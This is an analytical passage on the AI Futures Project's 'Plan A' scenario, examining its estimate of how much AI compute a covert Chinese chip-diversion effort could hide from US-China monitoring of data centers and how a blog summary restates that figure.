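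In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation and not a prediction, the United States and China agree to put nearly all AI chips into mutually monitored data centers. The group's analysis of covert projects, quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal, could obtain 0.1–1.4% of the world's AI compute without the US getting unambiguous evidence. This range is an 80% interval and assumes that the US carries out the plan's policies competently.

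If the distribution is log-normal, the 90% interval is about 0.07–2.0%. The published range equals 20,000 to 280,000 H100e out of a stock of 20 million, or about 0.1 to 1.5 times the size of the illustrative site. Public estimates are not nearly accurate enough to check this by subtraction. Even Epoch AI's range for chips smuggled to China is several times wider. The scenario's much smaller figure depends on governments having customer records and inspectors that outside analysts don't have.

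*Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, reports the result as being able to track down 98.5% of existing chips. That is close to the pessimistic end of the 80% interval, where 1.4% remains hidden, so the group presumably expects to do better in most cases. But the single figure leaves out the one-in-ten chance, normal for an 80% interval, that the hidden share is above the upper end.

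The percentage also doesn't show how large a covert project could become. The same discussion mentions a median of 1.5 million H100e for such a project, before any allowance for detection. That would be 1.4% or less of the world's compute only if the total were at least 107 million H100e, more than five times the 20.2 million in Koopmanschap and Barten's count. The AI Futures Project says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain about them.
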